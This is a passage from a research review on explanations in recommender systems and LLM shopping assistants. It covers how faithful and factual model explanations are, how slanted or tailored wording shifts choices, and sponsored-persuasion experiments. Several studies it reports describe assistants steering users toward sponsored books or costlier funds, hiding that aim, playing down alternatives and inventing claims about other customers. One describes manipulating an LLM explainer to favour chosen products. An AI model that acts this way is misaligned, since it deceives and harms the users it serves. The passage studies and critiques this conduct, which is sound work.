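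The provider can also choose the wording. *Nudging Sustainable Choices through LLM-Generated Recommendation Explanations* found that wording the same sustainability facts differently affected what people chose. Maes and colleagues add that a provider might describe a different kind of process to make its system look more advanced or more respectful of privacy. For example, "because you like spy films" sounds less intrusive than "because we compared your viewing with that of a million other people".

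Carli, Najjar and Calvaresi, in *Risk and Exposure of XAI in Persuasion and Argumentation*, argue that even a correct explanation can be manipulative if it supports a goal that the user didn't agree to. For example, if Paul asks for help to spend less and the assistant promotes the hotels that earn it the most, its explanation can be manipulative even if it describes the rooms accurately. Their definition of manipulation also covers incorrect explanations that support an agreed goal. This seems too broad, because it would count honest mistakes as manipulation.

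Someone other than the provider may also be able to slant explanations. Chen, Ma and colleagues showed in *Exposing the Biased Vulnerabilities of Large Language Models in Explainable Recommender Systems* that a language model can be made to write much more persuasive explanations for chosen products, while its explanations for other products stay about as persuasive as before. The ranking can come from a separate, unchanged model, in which case an audit of the ranking alone would miss the problem.

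In a simulation where GPT-3.5-turbo played the shoppers, 20% to 50% of those with established preferences switched to the favoured product. The model's judgements of how persuasive the explanations were only partly matched those of ten human volunteers. The result shows that the weakness exists, but not how many real people would switch.

### How often explanations are wrong

Studies of factuality and faithfulness measure different failures, so their error rates can't be combined into one figure. Kabongo and Guigue (2025), in *On the Factual Consistency of Text-based Explainable Recommendation Models*, tested factuality in six systems that explain product recommendations. They split each explanation into single statements and used a language model to judge whether the customer's own review of the product supported each one. An explanation with one supported statement out of four would score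 25%. Average scores ranged from 4.38% to 32.88%, depending on the system and the type of product.

An unsupported statement isn't necessarily false. A jumper may be warm even if the buyer wrote only about its colour. But in a separate test, some systems' statements contradicted the reviews more than they agreed with them, so missing information can't explain all of the low scores. The systems were also fairly old, and the most advanced used a small language model from 2023. A more lasting finding is that all six scored well on a standard measure of text similarity, between 0.81 and 0.90 out of 1. Developers who rely on that measure could easily miss the problem.

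Pawar, Ramanayake and colleagues (2026), in *Necessary or Sufficient?*, tested faithfulness in eight more recent models from the Claude, GPT and Gemini families. Each model matched 100 invented clients with one of 13 financial advisers and named the three facts about the client that had influenced it most. There were 18 facts per client, including age, assets and financial goals. To check the answers, the researchers changed one fact at a time, asked again three times, and calculated

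$$N(f) = \frac{\text{trials in which changing fact } f \text{ changed the adviser}}{\text{all valid trials}}.$$

This measures how necessary the fact was. They also tested whether the fact alone was sufficient by hiding the other 17 facts and counting how often the model still chose the same adviser.

In 57.6% of the responses, at least one unnamed fact was more necessary than the weakest of the three named in the explanation. The figure for sufficiency was 58.1%. This test is demanding because any of the 15 unnamed facts could outrank the weakest named one. Across all the clients, the facts named most often were also mostly the most influential, with a rank correlation of 0.903 for necessity. The explanations are therefore a fair guide to what usually matters to a model, but they explain individual recommendations poorly.

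More reasoning before answering seems to help. GPT-5.4 left out a more sufficient fact in 76% of its responses with reasoning switched off, and in 40% at the highest reasoning setting. Its ranking of the three facts did not improve as steadily.

Users' ratings are unlikely to reveal these errors. Wardatzky and colleagues asked 216 people to rate explanations from 1 to 5 on qualities such as transparency and persuasiveness. Explanations that followed the recommender's actual path had the lowest average, 3.12. The highest average, 3.63, was for explanations from a prompt that told the model to make the system more transparent but gave it no information about the system or the user's tastes. Length may account for some of the difference, because the path explanations were about one sentence long and people tended to prefer longer ones.

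The participants were also judging recommendations made for other people. Nora would probably notice if a site praised her for watching a film she had never seen, but she would find it much harder to spot a false account of how the site had chosen her hotel.

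## What slanted and tailored explanations do to choices

A travel site can count how many people book a hotel after reading an explanation, but the count doesn't show whether they booked the right one. Mustafa Bilgic and Raymond Mooney addressed this problem in *Explaining Recommendations: Satisfaction vs. Promotion* (2005). In their terms, an explanation promotes an item if it makes people value it more than they would with fuller information, and produces satisfaction if their opinion stays the same once they know the item well. Later researchers mostly call this second effect "effectiveness" and use "satisfaction" for how much people like the explanation itself.

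### Measuring promotion

Bilgic and Mooney proposed a measure in which people rate an item after seeing an explanation and again with fuller information, and the second rating is subtracted from the first. Gedikli and colleagues later used this measure with film trailers. *Evaluating the effectiveness of explanations for recommender systems* explains that people are meant to try the item before the second rating, but researchers often replace the trial with something easier. Bilgic and Mooney, for example, had people read online reviews of books instead of the books themselves.

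Suppose Nora rates the four Porto hotels on a scale of 1 to 7. The invented figures below show how she would rate them with full information, and after seeing only one kind of explanation beside every hotel.

| Hotel | Full information | "Nine in ten guests loved it" | Price, location and noise | "Open all year" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Station | 2 | 6 | 2 | 4 |
| Garden | 6 | 6 | 5 | 4 |
| Old Town | 3 | 6 | 4 | 4 |
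| Harbour | 5 | 6 | 5 | 4 |
| Average difference | – | +2 | 0 | 0 |
| Average size of difference | – | 2 | 0.5 | 1.5 |

The praise leads Nora to overrate the hotels by two points on average. For both the useful facts and the empty line about opening times, the average difference is zero because positive and negative errors cancel out. If the sign of each error is ignored, the average error is 0.5 points for the useful facts and 1.5 for the opening times. Bilgic and Mooney guarded against this cancelling by also checking the correlation between the two ratings. "Open all year" would fail that check because Nora gives every hotel the same 4.

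Ignoring the sign gives "Open all year" a better score than the praise, even though the phrase gives Nora no useful information, because a rating in the middle of a seven-point scale can never be wrong by more than three points. Researchers therefore need to look at how the ratings are spread. They also need to count the people who decline to give a rating, since an explanation that leaves someone without an opinion hasn't helped them.

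In an earlier study by Tintarev and Masthoff, people found overselling less helpful than underselling, and they minded overselling more when the purchase was expensive.

Bilgic and Mooney tested a bar chart showing how people with similar tastes had rated a book. According to Gedikli and colleagues, such charts promoted items well but made it harder for people to judge an item's true quality. As a remedy, Bilgic and Mooney tried keywords about the book's content.

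### Leaving out the good points or the bad ones

An explanation can change what people choose without containing a false statement. In *Measuring the Impact of Explanation Bias*, Balog, Radlinski and Petrov (2023) varied how many good and bad points an explanation included. Their 129 participants first marked which of 400 films they had seen and whether they had liked them. Three recommendation methods then jointly predicted how much each person would like the films they hadn't seen.

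Each participant made 12 choices, each time imagining that they were travelling and could watch one of three films for free. One film came from the top third of their predicted ranking, one from the middle third and one from the bottom third. Participants saw each film's title, poster and synopsis, and in ten of the 12 choices they also saw an explanation.

The researchers collected good and bad points about every film from customer reviews, such as "full of action" and "predictable". A neutral explanation contained two of each. A slanted one contained three good points and one bad, four good points, or the reverse of either. In each slanted test, one film chosen at random got the slanted explanation and the other two got neutral ones. The table shows how often people chose a film when its explanation was neutral, favourable or unfavourable, with 95% margins of error in percentage points.

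| Film | Neutral | Favourable | Unfavourable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Predicted favourite | 40% (±7) | 49% (±9) | 37% (±9) |
| Middle | 28% (±7) | 42% (±9) | 30% (±8) |
| Least suitable | 32% (±7) | 38% (±9) | 21% (±7) |

Balog and colleagues highlight a relative rise of almost 19% for the least suitable film when it had a favourable explanation, and a relative fall of 9% for the predicted favourite when it had an unfavourable one. In percentage points, the rise was six and the fall was three. Both changes are small compared with the margins of error, so neither is good evidence of an effect.

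Other figures in the table are more convincing. A favourable explanation raised the middle film's share by 14 points, or half of its neutral share. The least suitable film got 38% of choices with a favourable explanation and 21% with an unfavourable one, and their margins don't overlap. For the other two films, the gap between favourable and unfavourable was 12 points. A designer can therefore influence choices a fair amount just by selecting which true points to include, at least when people are choosing between unfamiliar films.

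It's less clear that the slant led people to worse films. Without explanations, participants chose the predicted favourite 43% of the time and the least suitable film 26% of the time, compared with 33% each for random picking. The predictions were only a rough guide to people's tastes, so someone who switched to the "least suitable" film may have enjoyed it. Nobody watched the films and rated them again, so the experiment could measure persuasiveness but not promotion in Bilgic and Mooney's sense.

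Neutral explanations may also have influenced choices. When they were added, the least suitable film's share rose from 26% to 32%, putting it ahead of the middle film. Balog and colleagues suggest that a mixture of good and bad points may encourage people to take a chance on something, though they can't rule out noise.

The format of the explanation may matter too. Every participant saw some explanations as lists with thumbs-up and thumbs-down icons, and others as sentences that a language model wrote from similar points. For the least suitable film, the gap between favourable and unfavourable explanations was 21 points with lists and 12 points with sentences. The difference between formats is uncertain because the figures used to calculate these gaps each have a margin of error of 10 to 12 points. Still, it is plausible that four thumbs-up icons in a row have more effect than the same praise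 in a sentence.

### The same fact in different words

Designers can also keep a fact and change how they express it. *Nudging Sustainable Choices through LLM-Generated Recommendation Explanations* reports two experiments on this, one with 262 people choosing instant coffee and one with 267 choosing a hotel in Vienna. Participants selected and ranked the features they wanted, and the system found four items that matched the same top features. Two also had an environmental attribute, such as recyclable packaging for the coffee or a Green Key certificate for the hotel.

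A language model wrote a two-sentence explanation for every item. The baseline group read only about how well each item matched their preferences. For the two greener items, each of the other groups also read one of three versions: a plain mention of the environmental attribute, a framed version that described its benefits, or a "social norm" version about other customers choosing the item because of that attribute. The table combines both experiments. An odds ratio of 2 means that the odds of choosing a greener item doubled, after adjusting for differences such as age and environmental values. Brackets show 95% confidence intervals.

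| Explanation | Chose a greener item | Odds ratio against baseline | Odds ratio against plain mention |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preferences only (baseline) | 51% | – | – |
| Plain mention | 54% | 1.08 (0.66–1.77) | – |
| Framed as a benefit | 69% | 2.39 (1.43–3.99) | 2.21 (1.31–3.73) |
| Social norm | 67% | 1.89 (1.14–3.15) | 1.75 (1.05–2.93) |

The last column gives the fairest test of wording because it compares each explanation with the plain mention. The greener items carried a sustainability badge in every group except the baseline, so comparisons with the baseline mix the effect of the text with that of the badge. Compared with the plain mention, framing raised the greener share by 15 percentage points and the social norm raised it by 13. The intervals are wide, and the one for the social norm barely excludes zero.

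The badge may also have strengthened the effect of the wording. The researchers added it because text without a badge had a markedly weaker effect in a pilot study. Their results therefore apply to framed text beside a badge, and the same text alone might have a much smaller effect.

The researchers conclude that plain disclosure doesn't change choices. Their data are too imprecise for such a firm conclusion, because the interval from 0.66 to 1.77 is compatible with a share of greener choices between about 41% and 65%. Their evidence that framing works better than plain disclosure is stronger than their evidence that plain disclosure has no effect.

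The social-norm result has a more serious problem, because the model seems to have made up the customer behaviour it described. One explanation told participants that many guests booking in the area had chosen a hotel for its Green Key certificate. The researchers checked whether the hotel had the certificate, and found support for 99.2% of the environmental statements in all the explanations. They report no such check on the statements about other guests. The prompt asked the model to describe what similar customers "actually did", but the paper describes giving it only the user's preferences and the item's attributes. The items also appeared under invented brand names. The 67% may therefore show the effect of a false claim about popularity.

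The framed explanations were closer to the facts but still exaggerated. One credited a hotel's certificate with "helping preserve the planet for generations to come". In the published examples for one coffee, the plain explanation mentions recycled packaging and the framed one mentions recyclable packaging. The packet might be both, but these are different facts, so the two explanations differ in more than wording.

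The experiments also made it unusually easy for wording to influence choices. The four items matched each participant's preferences about equally well, and the page hid prices, real brands and customer ratings. With so little else to distinguish the items, one sentence about packaging could settle the choice. In a real booking, a €20 price difference might easily outweigh that sentence. Participants weren't spending money, either. The paper cites evidence that nudges often have much larger effects in academic studies than when organisations use them at scale.

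The effect was similar for coffee and hotels, and the researchers suggest that personalisation may be one reason. They can't test this, because every group got personalised explanations.

### Explanations built around the user's tastes

Personalisation could make an explanation more effective by selecting the facts a particular reader needs. If Paul chooses films by their director, the director's name should help him more than the age rating. *The Effectiveness of Personalized Movie Explanations* (Tintarev and Masthoff, 2008) tested this idea with 46 people, who each rated ten films.

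Participants first entered their favourite actors, directors and genres, and said which features mattered most to them. One group then saw a generic line about whether a film was in the top 100 on the film site IMDb. Another saw the film's genre and a randomly chosen fact, such as its average rating. A third saw the genre and the feature they cared about most, with a note if the film included one of their favourites. Everyone then read Amazon reviews and rated the films again.

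The same researchers later repeated the experiment without cover pictures, ran a version with cameras, and finally had people watch short films instead of reading reviews. The next table gives the results of all four experiments. The "gap" is the average size of the difference between the two ratings, so a smaller gap means a more effective explanation. "Liking" is people's rating of the explanation itself, from 1 to 7, before they read the reviews or watched the film. Each cell lists the figures for the generic, feature-based and personalised explanations, in that order.

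| Experiment | People | Gap | Liking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Films, with reviews | 46 | 1.38 / 1.14 / 1.40 | 2.38 / 2.50 / 3.09 |
| Films, repeated | 33 | – / 0.96 / 1.33 | – / 2.72 / 3.31 |
| Cameras, with reviews | 47 | 1.77 / 1.14 / 1.88 | 2.83 / 2.38 / 3.27 |
| Short films, watched | 48 | 1.09 / 1.78 / 1.69 | 2.55 / 3.51 / 3.21 |

Personalised explanations were never significantly more effective than feature-based ones that ignored the person's tastes. For cameras, they were significantly less effective. They were also less effective for films in the first two experiments, but those differences could be due to chance.

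People did tend to like the personalised explanations more. These explanations had the highest average rating in the first three experiments, although their lead over the feature-based ones was significant only in the first and third. In the last experiment, the feature-based explanations scored slightly higher. Participants gave these ratings before watching anything, so watching can't explain the change. A more likely reason is that the personalised explanations often named actors nobody recognised, including voice actors from cartoons. One participant complained that the director's name was even less recognisable than the actors'.

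The camera experiment suggests how personalisation could backfire. The feature-based explanation always gave the camera's type, brand and price, the features that a group of university staff and photography club members had rated most important. The personalised version gave three features that each participant had chosen, such as zoom. In the personalised group, 1.6% of ratings were missing, compared with 16.7% in the feature-based group. Reading about their chosen features made people readier to judge a camera, but their judgements were less accurate. Part of the difference in accuracy may come from the missing ratings, since people in the feature-based group could skip the cameras they found hardest to judge.

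Missing ratings also explain why the generic line looks so good in the short-film experiment. People who saw it declined to rate the film 28.9% of the time, and many of the others gave a rating in the middle of the scale. The line's small gap is partly due to the "Open all year" effect. The explanations still helped people form an opinion. Across all three groups, participants gave no rating in 35.6% of cases when they knew only the title, and in 15.9% after reading an explanation.

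These results don't show that personalised explanations oversold the items. In all four experiments, the first ratings were slightly lower with personalised explanations than with feature-based ones, and people on average underestimated the items whichever explanation they saw. But the films were chosen at random, and the system warned people when a film belonged to a genre they disliked. A shop that mentioned a customer's tastes only when they favoured the product could get a different result. Tintarev and Masthoff cite a study by Carenini and Moore in which arguments tailored to what a house buyer cared about made people more likely to choose the house.

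The generic explanation for cameras, a bar chart of customer reviews, did not oversell them, although the researchers expected it to, as Bilgic and Mooney's chart had done with books. Several participants distrusted the near-unanimous praise, and one wrote that "everybody cannot possibly rate this good". However, the fuller information also came from Amazon reviews, and 88% of the reviews for these cameras were good. If the reviews were too generous, the ratings based on the chart and the "informed" ratings would both be too high, and comparing them would not reveal the overselling.

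### Connecting a recommendation to the user's history

The explanations in those experiments came from simple templates. A language model can write more fluent ones and compare a new film with several that the user has seen. *Contextualizing Recommendation Explanations with LLMs* (Feng, Feuerriegel and Shrestha, 2026) tested such explanations with 759 people in the United States. Participants picked the films they had seen from a list of ten popular ones. They then got recommendations with no explanation, a generic explanation, or a "contextualised" one that connected the film to their viewing history. GPT-4 Turbo wrote both kinds of explanation.

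On a scale from 1 to 7, people's willingness to watch the recommended film averaged 4.61 with no explanation, 4.36 with a generic one and 4.85 with a contextualised one. All three differences were significant in the main tests. A further analysis accounted for most people rating several films, and estimated that a contextualised explanation raised willingness by 0.28 points over no explanation. The standard error was 0.13, so the true gain could be anywhere from close to zero to about half a point.

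The larger gap of 0.49 points between contextualised and generic explanations may not be due to context alone. The generic text for *Interstellar* described the film as "like a space burrito packed with sci-fi goodness", while the contextualised text compared it with *Inception*, *Gladiator* and *Mad Max: Fury Road*. People who disliked the jokes could have preferred the contextualised text even if they had never seen those films. A better comparison would use the same style in both versions and mention other films in both, with one version limited to films the participant had seen.

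Feng and colleagues also found that people rated their willingness to watch about 0.1 points higher for each additional film they had seen that the system had on record. The researchers didn't randomly assign the number of films, which depended on what people had already watched, so it may partly reflect differences between people.

The largest improvement was in a combined score for trust, understanding the basis of the recommendation, and being able to give feedback on it. The score rose from 4.94 with no explanation to 5.38 with a contextualised one. The prompt contained a film and a viewing history, with an instruction to highlight how the film would appeal to that viewer. The model would have found a connection even if it had nothing to do with why the film was chosen. The viewing history recorded only what people had seen, so an explanation could praise a film for resembling one they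 had hated.

Even the group with no explanations gave fairly high scores for how well "the text" helped them. Interviews showed that many participants had judged the film and the explanation together, despite instructions to rate the explanation, so the scores probably reflect both. The researchers excluded almost half of the 1,401 people who completed the survey, for reasons such as failing attention checks or answering too fast.

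These results are compatible with those of Tintarev and Masthoff because the experiments measured different outcomes. Feng and colleagues asked whether people wanted to watch a film but did not measure whether they liked it. A contextualised explanation could raise ratings of interest in a film either by helping people recognise that they would enjoy it or by overselling it.

Feng and colleagues summarise two smaller studies. In an experiment with 94 people, Silva and colleagues found that participants considered personalised explanations more effective when the recommended film was less relevant to them. The explanations may have helped by revealing an unexpected connection, or they may have made a weak recommendation look better. In a study of fitness plans with 341 people, Sun and colleagues found that participants trusted recommendations less when the explanation revealed that the system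 had used their friends' activity, so mentioning personal data can put people off even when it makes an explanation more relevant.

### Do different people need different explanations?

A system could also match the style of an explanation to a person's character. An obvious trait to use is "need for cognition", psychologists' term for how much someone enjoys thinking hard. Someone with a high need for cognition might want the full comparison of four hotels, while someone with a low need might prefer a single reason. None of the experiments described so far in this section measured this trait.

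Testing such an idea requires more than showing that a trait goes with higher ratings. Suppose $T$ is 1 for people who get a detailed explanation and 0 for people who get a short one, and $z$ is their score for some trait. A simple model of the response is

$$Y = \beta_0 + \beta_1 T + \beta_2 z + \beta_3 T z.$$

Here $\beta_2$ shows whether people with more of the trait respond more positively in general, and $\beta_3$ shows whether they respond differently to the detailed explanation. A designer needs to know $\beta_3$ before tailoring the explanation, because if it is zero, the same explanation is best for everyone, however large $\beta_2$ is.

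Feng and colleagues write that contextualised explanations benefit people more if they are more engaged with recommenders. Their published model doesn't test this. In the model, people who watched more films and found recommenders more useful gave higher ratings overall ($\beta_2$), but no term combines either trait with the type of explanation.

The sustainability experiments have the same gap. People with stronger environmental values were more likely to choose the greener items, with the odds rising by about 30% for each point on a seven-point scale, but the paper doesn't report whether framing also affected them more. It leaves personalised nudging to future work. It cites a 2026 study by Alves and colleagues, in which explanations matched to people's personality could make recommendations seem more persuasive, clearer and more accurate. This supports tailoring by personality, although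 the finding is about people's impressions of the recommendations, not their choices.

Many researchers design new kinds of explanation without testing them on users. Hernandez-Bocanegra and Ziegler, in *Explaining Review-Based Recommendations*, blame this for much of the uncertainty about how best to present explanations for different aims.

### What tailoring adds to wording

The evidence that wording and selection affect choices is stronger and more direct than the evidence that tailoring does. Balog and colleagues changed people's choices by 12 to 17 points by switching between favourable and unfavourable explanations, and everyone who saw a given version for a film read the same content. The sustainability experiments produced differences of 13 to 15 points between groups whose explanations were all equally personalised. Tailoring to viewing history added about a quarter of a point on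 a seven-point scale of willingness to watch. These units don't convert into each other, so the results don't show that wording has a larger effect than tailoring.

No experiment here combined slant with tailoring, although a commercial system could easily do so. If Nora sleeps badly, an explanation for the Old Town could mention its central location and leave out the noise. For Paul, who sleeps through anything but hates stairs, it could mention the noise and leave out the missing lift. Each explanation would look balanced but omit the drawback that mattered to that reader. A test would need four versions of the explanation, with slant, tailoring, both or neither. It would also have to ask people about the hotel again once they knew about the noise or the stairs.

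Tailored slant might have a considerably stronger effect than the slant that Balog and colleagues tested. Many of their participants probably read good and bad points they didn't care about, which would have weakened the effect. The camera experiment gives some reason to doubt this, because the features that people said they cared about poorly predicted how much they would like a camera.

### Liking an explanation and acting on it

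Companies and researchers often ask users to rate explanations because ratings are easy to collect. In the sustainability experiments, people who read the plain mention rated the explanations as more helpful for choosing than the baseline group did, by 0.47 points out of 7. Framing raised the ratings by almost the same amount, 0.50 points, but the greener share was 69% with framing and 54% with the plain mention. The helpfulness ratings alone would not have revealed this difference in choices.

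People's satisfaction with their choice averaged 5.78 in the baseline group and was at most 0.07 points higher in the other groups. The researchers take this as a sign that steering people towards greener items didn't make them less satisfied. But participants answered straight after an imaginary purchase, without having tasted the coffee or slept in the hotel, so they had little chance to be disappointed.

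Ratings of how easy the choice felt followed behaviour more closely than the other ratings did. Framing raised them by 0.84 points and the social norm by 0.40, while the plain mention had no significant effect. The researchers suggest that framing and norms gave people a quick way to choose between similar items. This fits the data, but an easy choice isn't necessarily a good one, and an invented claim about other guests can also make a choice easier.

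How much users like an explanation is also a poor guide to how effective it is. People in the camera experiment preferred the personalised explanations to the feature-based ones, but made less accurate judgements after reading them, so a site that chose explanations by user ratings would have chosen the less effective kind.

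## Shopping assistants that recommend for a sponsor

On a typical travel site, separate programs rank the hotels, pick the photographs and write the explanations. A conversational recommender can use one language model to ask the questions, search the catalogue, describe the hotels and give the reasons. Suppose the Old Town pays a higher commission than the other Porto hotels. It is then a sponsored item, which is one that the system has a commercial reason to promote. The model can ask Nora whether she wants to be central, describe the Old Town in four lively sentences and the Garden in one flat sentence, and then remind her that she wanted to be central.

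A shopping assistant can also respond when a shopper hesitates, which a fixed line of text under a product can't do. *Experimental Evidence That Conversational Artificial Intelligence Can Steer Consumer Behavior Without Detection* (Werner, Soraperra and colleagues, 2024) includes a conversation with an assistant instructed to favour Haruki Murakami's novel *Norwegian Wood* over his *Kafka on the Shore*. The user said they liked fantasy and crime. The assistant admitted that *Kafka*, in which cats talk, was closer to fantasy, but then used the user's taste as a reason to choose something else, asking whether it wasn't exciting to try a book outside one's usual genres. When the user agreed, it suggested that such an adventurous reader might find *Norwegian Wood*, a realistic story about love and loss, particularly compelling.

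### Five ways to promote a book

The largest test of sponsored assistants so far is *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro, 2026), which reports two experiments with a total of 2,012 people in the United States who regularly read e-books. Each person chose one book from a catalogue of 5,495 Kindle titles and expected to receive it afterwards. The software randomly selected a fifth of the books each person saw and treated them as sponsored.

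One group used an ordinary search page, which listed ten books at a time with the two sponsored ones at the top. The other four groups talked to an assistant that ran on one of five models: Claude Opus 4.5, GPT-5.2, DeepSeek v3.2, Qwen3 235b or Gemini 3 Pro. Each catalogue search returned the five closest matches, one of them sponsored. The assistant showed its recommendations in a row that the user could swipe through. The table shows the share of each group that chose a sponsored book, with 95% confidence intervals in brackets, and a score for how well people detected the promotion.

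| Group | Treatment of sponsored books | Chose a sponsored book | Detection score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search placement | Top of each results page | 22.4% (18.3–26.5) | 2.9% |
| Chat placement | First in the row, with neutral descriptions | 26.8% (22.5–31.2) | 3.6% |
| Persuasion | Same layout, but the assistant had instructions to persuade people to choose them | 61.2% (56.4–65.9) | 17.9% |
| Labelled persuasion | Persuasion, with a warning and "Sponsored" labels | 55.5% (50.6–60.4) | 35.1% |
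| Concealed persuasion | Persuasion, with an instruction to hide it | 40.7% (35.9–45.5) | 9.5% |

Someone who picked a book at random would choose a sponsored one 20% of the time. With search placement, the rate did not significantly exceed 20%, which is surprising given how strongly position affects hotel searches. Perhaps people choosing a single book to read look through the whole page. With chat placement, the rate did exceed 20%, but chat placement wasn't significantly more effective than search placement.

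Most of the difference came from the instruction to persuade, which raised the sponsored share by 34.4 percentage points over chat placement. Roughly a third of the people in the persuasion group therefore chose a sponsored book when they would otherwise have chosen another. The five models did not differ significantly, but only about 80 people per group used each model, so the study could have missed a ten-point gap between two of them.

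The effect is much larger than the 12 to 17 points that Balog and colleagues found with slanted explanations of films. The two experiments differ in many ways, but one likely reason for the gap is that only one film in each set of three had a slanted explanation, while the shopping assistants could praise the sponsored book and play down all the others in the same reply.

The experiment can't show how much of the effect came from the dialogue, because no group saw persuasive descriptions on an ordinary search page. The assistants also wrote their own catalogue searches, so the persuasion and chat placement groups may have seen somewhat different books.

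### Who noticed

After choosing, participants said whether the system had seemed biased or steered them, and if so, which books it had promoted. The detection score is the average share of the named books that were sponsored, counting anyone who reported no bias as zero. In the persuasion group, only 22.3% reported bias, but 80.1% of the books they named were sponsored. Most people therefore scored zero because they reported no bias. When the assistant concealed its aim, 14.6% reported bias, and 68.0% of the books they named were sponsored.

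Concealment cut the share of sponsored choices by 20.5 points, but the share was still 13.8 points higher than with chat placement. A company worried about complaints might well accept that reduction.

The score for labelled persuasion is harder to interpret. People who saw "Sponsored" beside a book scored only 35.1%, but this doesn't show that two-thirds of them overlooked the labels. The question was about bias, and someone who took the label for an ordinary advertisement could reasonably answer that the assistant hadn't been biased. Salvi and colleagues suggest that people noticed which books had labels without connecting this to how the assistant was talking.

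In an experiment by Werner and colleagues, far more people, about 61%, recognised that the assistant was trying to influence them. In January 2024, 528 people in the United Kingdom spent up to ten minutes asking a GPT-4 assistant about the Murakami novels *Norwegian Wood* and *Kafka on the Shore*, then said which one they would buy. The assistant had instructions to favour one book subtly without lying. When it favoured *Norwegian Wood*, 70% of participants chose *Norwegian Wood*, compared with 34% when it favoured *Kafka on the Shore*.

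Several differences could explain why 61% noticed the steering in one experiment and 22.3% in the other. A preference for one book is easier to spot when the assistant has only two to discuss. Werner and colleagues also told participants beforehand that the assistant served a seller who preferred to sell some books over others, and offered a £2 bonus for correct answers about the steering. Some of the 61% may have been guessing, although 96.3% of them also named the right book.

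Noticing the steering helped people resist it a little at most. The direction of the steering changed the share who chose *Norwegian Wood* by about 30 percentage points among people who noticed it and 45 among those who didn't. This difference was not clearly significant ($p = 0.09$), and people who notice steering may differ in other ways from people who don't. The choice was hypothetical. There was also no group with a neutral assistant, so the overall gap of 36 points is between people steered in opposite directions, and only part of it would appear in a comparison with neutral advice.

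### Which wording went with success

Salvi and colleagues also defined 11 persuasive techniques, six that make a book sound better and five that make it sound worse, and used three language models to detect them in every description the assistants wrote. They counted a technique as present only if all three models agreed.

For each conversation, the researchers then calculated how unevenly the assistant had used each technique:

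$$\Delta_k = (\text{share of sponsored descriptions with technique } k) - (\text{share of other descriptions with technique } k).$$

They reversed the sign for the five negative techniques, so a higher $\Delta_k$ always favours the sponsored books. They then used a regression to estimate how the chance of a sponsored choice varied with all 11 values at once. The next table lists the three techniques that were significantly associated with success. The last column gives the estimated difference, in percentage points, between a conversation with no imbalance and one with the greatest possible imbalance.

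| Technique | Imbalance under persuasion | Imbalance under concealed persuasion | Association with a sponsored choice (95% CI) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Caveats or warnings about the other books | 55 points | 38 points | +20.9 (10.9–31.0) |
| Thin, flat descriptions of the other books | 42 points | 8 points | +18.9 (7.7–30.0) |
| Linking the sponsored book to the user's tastes | 65 points | 33 points | +11.8 (3.8–19.8) |

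If an assistant gave a caveat for half of the other books and none for the sponsored ones, $\Delta_k$ would be 0.5, and a sponsored choice would be about ten points more likely than with no imbalance. The two strongest associations are with ways of making the alternatives less attractive. Emotional language and superlatives had an even larger imbalance, 96 points, but no significant association with success. The assistants used them in nearly every persuasive conversation, so there was little variation to estimate their effect from. The table therefore can't show that warnings work better than praise.

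These figures are also associations, not causal effects. The researchers randomly assigned the instruction to persuade, but the assistant chose its techniques as each conversation developed. Suppose a reader asks for a short, cheerful novel and the sponsored book is one. The assistant can truthfully say that the book fits the request and warn that the others are long or sad. This reader would probably have picked the sponsored book anyway, but the conversation would count as a success for personalisation and caveats. Werner and colleagues suggest an experiment that forbids one technique at a time to measure the effect of each.

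Caveats can help shoppers, but even true ones are a problem when the assistant gives them about every item except the sponsored one. Outright invention was uncommon in the book experiment, and demonstrably false praise was only three points more common for sponsored books than for the others. The gap was 43 points for praise that sounded plausible but had no support in the catalogue.

Length may matter as much as any single technique. Descriptions of sponsored books were on average 67 words longer than those of other books when the assistant persuaded openly, and 29 words longer when it concealed its aim. The 11 techniques and several measures of language, including length, statistically account for over 90% of the gap in success between open and concealed persuasion. The assistants seem to have hidden their aim mainly by treating the books more equally, which also made their recommendations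 less persuasive.

### Did people end up with worse books?

People who are talked into a sponsored book may still like it. To check whether participants valued their choices, Salvi and colleagues let each of them keep the book or exchange it for $1. The share who kept it ranged from 30.3% to 38.7% across groups, and the differences were not significant. The researchers conclude that the assistants genuinely convinced people, who would otherwise have given up books they had been talked into.

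The test supports a weaker conclusion. Most people in every group preferred a dollar to their book, although the average price in the catalogue was $7.40, so few of them can have been very attached to their choice. The test also compares the book with a dollar, when it should compare it with the book the person would otherwise have chosen. If Nora valued one novel at $6 and a sponsored one at $2, she would keep either one rather than take the dollar. The test would find no difference, although the assistant had cost her $4 in value. She would also be judging the book right after the sales talk, before reading it.

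The keep rate could also have fallen among the people whose choices the assistant changed without noticeably lowering the group's average. With about 400 people per group, the margin of error for the difference between two keep rates is roughly 6.6 points. If persuasion changed the choices of 34 people in every 100, their keep rate would have to drop by 19 points to lower the group's average by that much, so a smaller drop could easily have gone undetected. Still, the equal keep rates make it unlikely that nearly everyone who changed their choice immediately felt they had picked a book they didn't want.

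The researchers then revealed the purpose of the experiment and which books were sponsored, and let people decide again. The keep rate fell by 1.2 points in the search group, which was not significant, by 3.2 points with chat placement and by about 5 points in each of the three persuasion groups. Since only about 35% had kept their books to begin with, a fall of 5 points is equal to about one in seven of them. They had learned nothing new about the story or the writing, so they were reacting to how they had come to choose the book, or to hearing the researchers describe it as manipulation. (Participants eventually received the book's price in cash because of a logistical problem, but nobody knew this when they made their choices.)

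The harm also depends on which items have sponsors. In this experiment, the software picked sponsored books at random from those that matched the search, so on average they suited the user about as well as the others. A real advertiser could target people who were likely to enjoy its book, which would make persuasion more effective and perhaps less harmful. A shop could also promote whatever earned it the most, including products that most customers would be better off without. The experiment didn't test either case.

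Greubel, Guhling and Herweg (2026), in *AI Persuasion and Financial-Decision Making*, measured harm more directly by giving people a choice with a right answer. Participants decided how much to pay into an index fund in each period, then chose between two providers whose funds tracked the same index. A regular payment of $x$ ends up worth

$$(x - \beta)(1 - \alpha)\,G,$$

where $\beta$ is a fee on each payment, $\alpha$ is the share that the provider takes at the end, and $G$ depends on the market and is the same for both providers. Suppose that provider A charges €1 per payment and 3% at the end, while provider B charges €3 and 1%. Someone who pays in €200 each time ends up with $193.03\,G$ from A and $195.03\,G$ from B, so B is better whatever the market does. For someone who pays in €50, A is better, with $47.53\,G$ against $46.53\,G$.

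A chatbot instructed to promote the better provider raised the share of people who chose it by 23.6 percentage points compared with no advice. When the chatbot was instructed to promote the worse provider, the share who chose the better one fell by 29.3 points. Human advisers who earned a commission also steered people towards the worse provider, but less effectively than a chatbot. The experiment shows that an assistant can persuade many people to choose an option certain to leave them with less money. However, the experiment used deliberately confusing fees, and people may be harder to mislead when they can judge a product for themselves.

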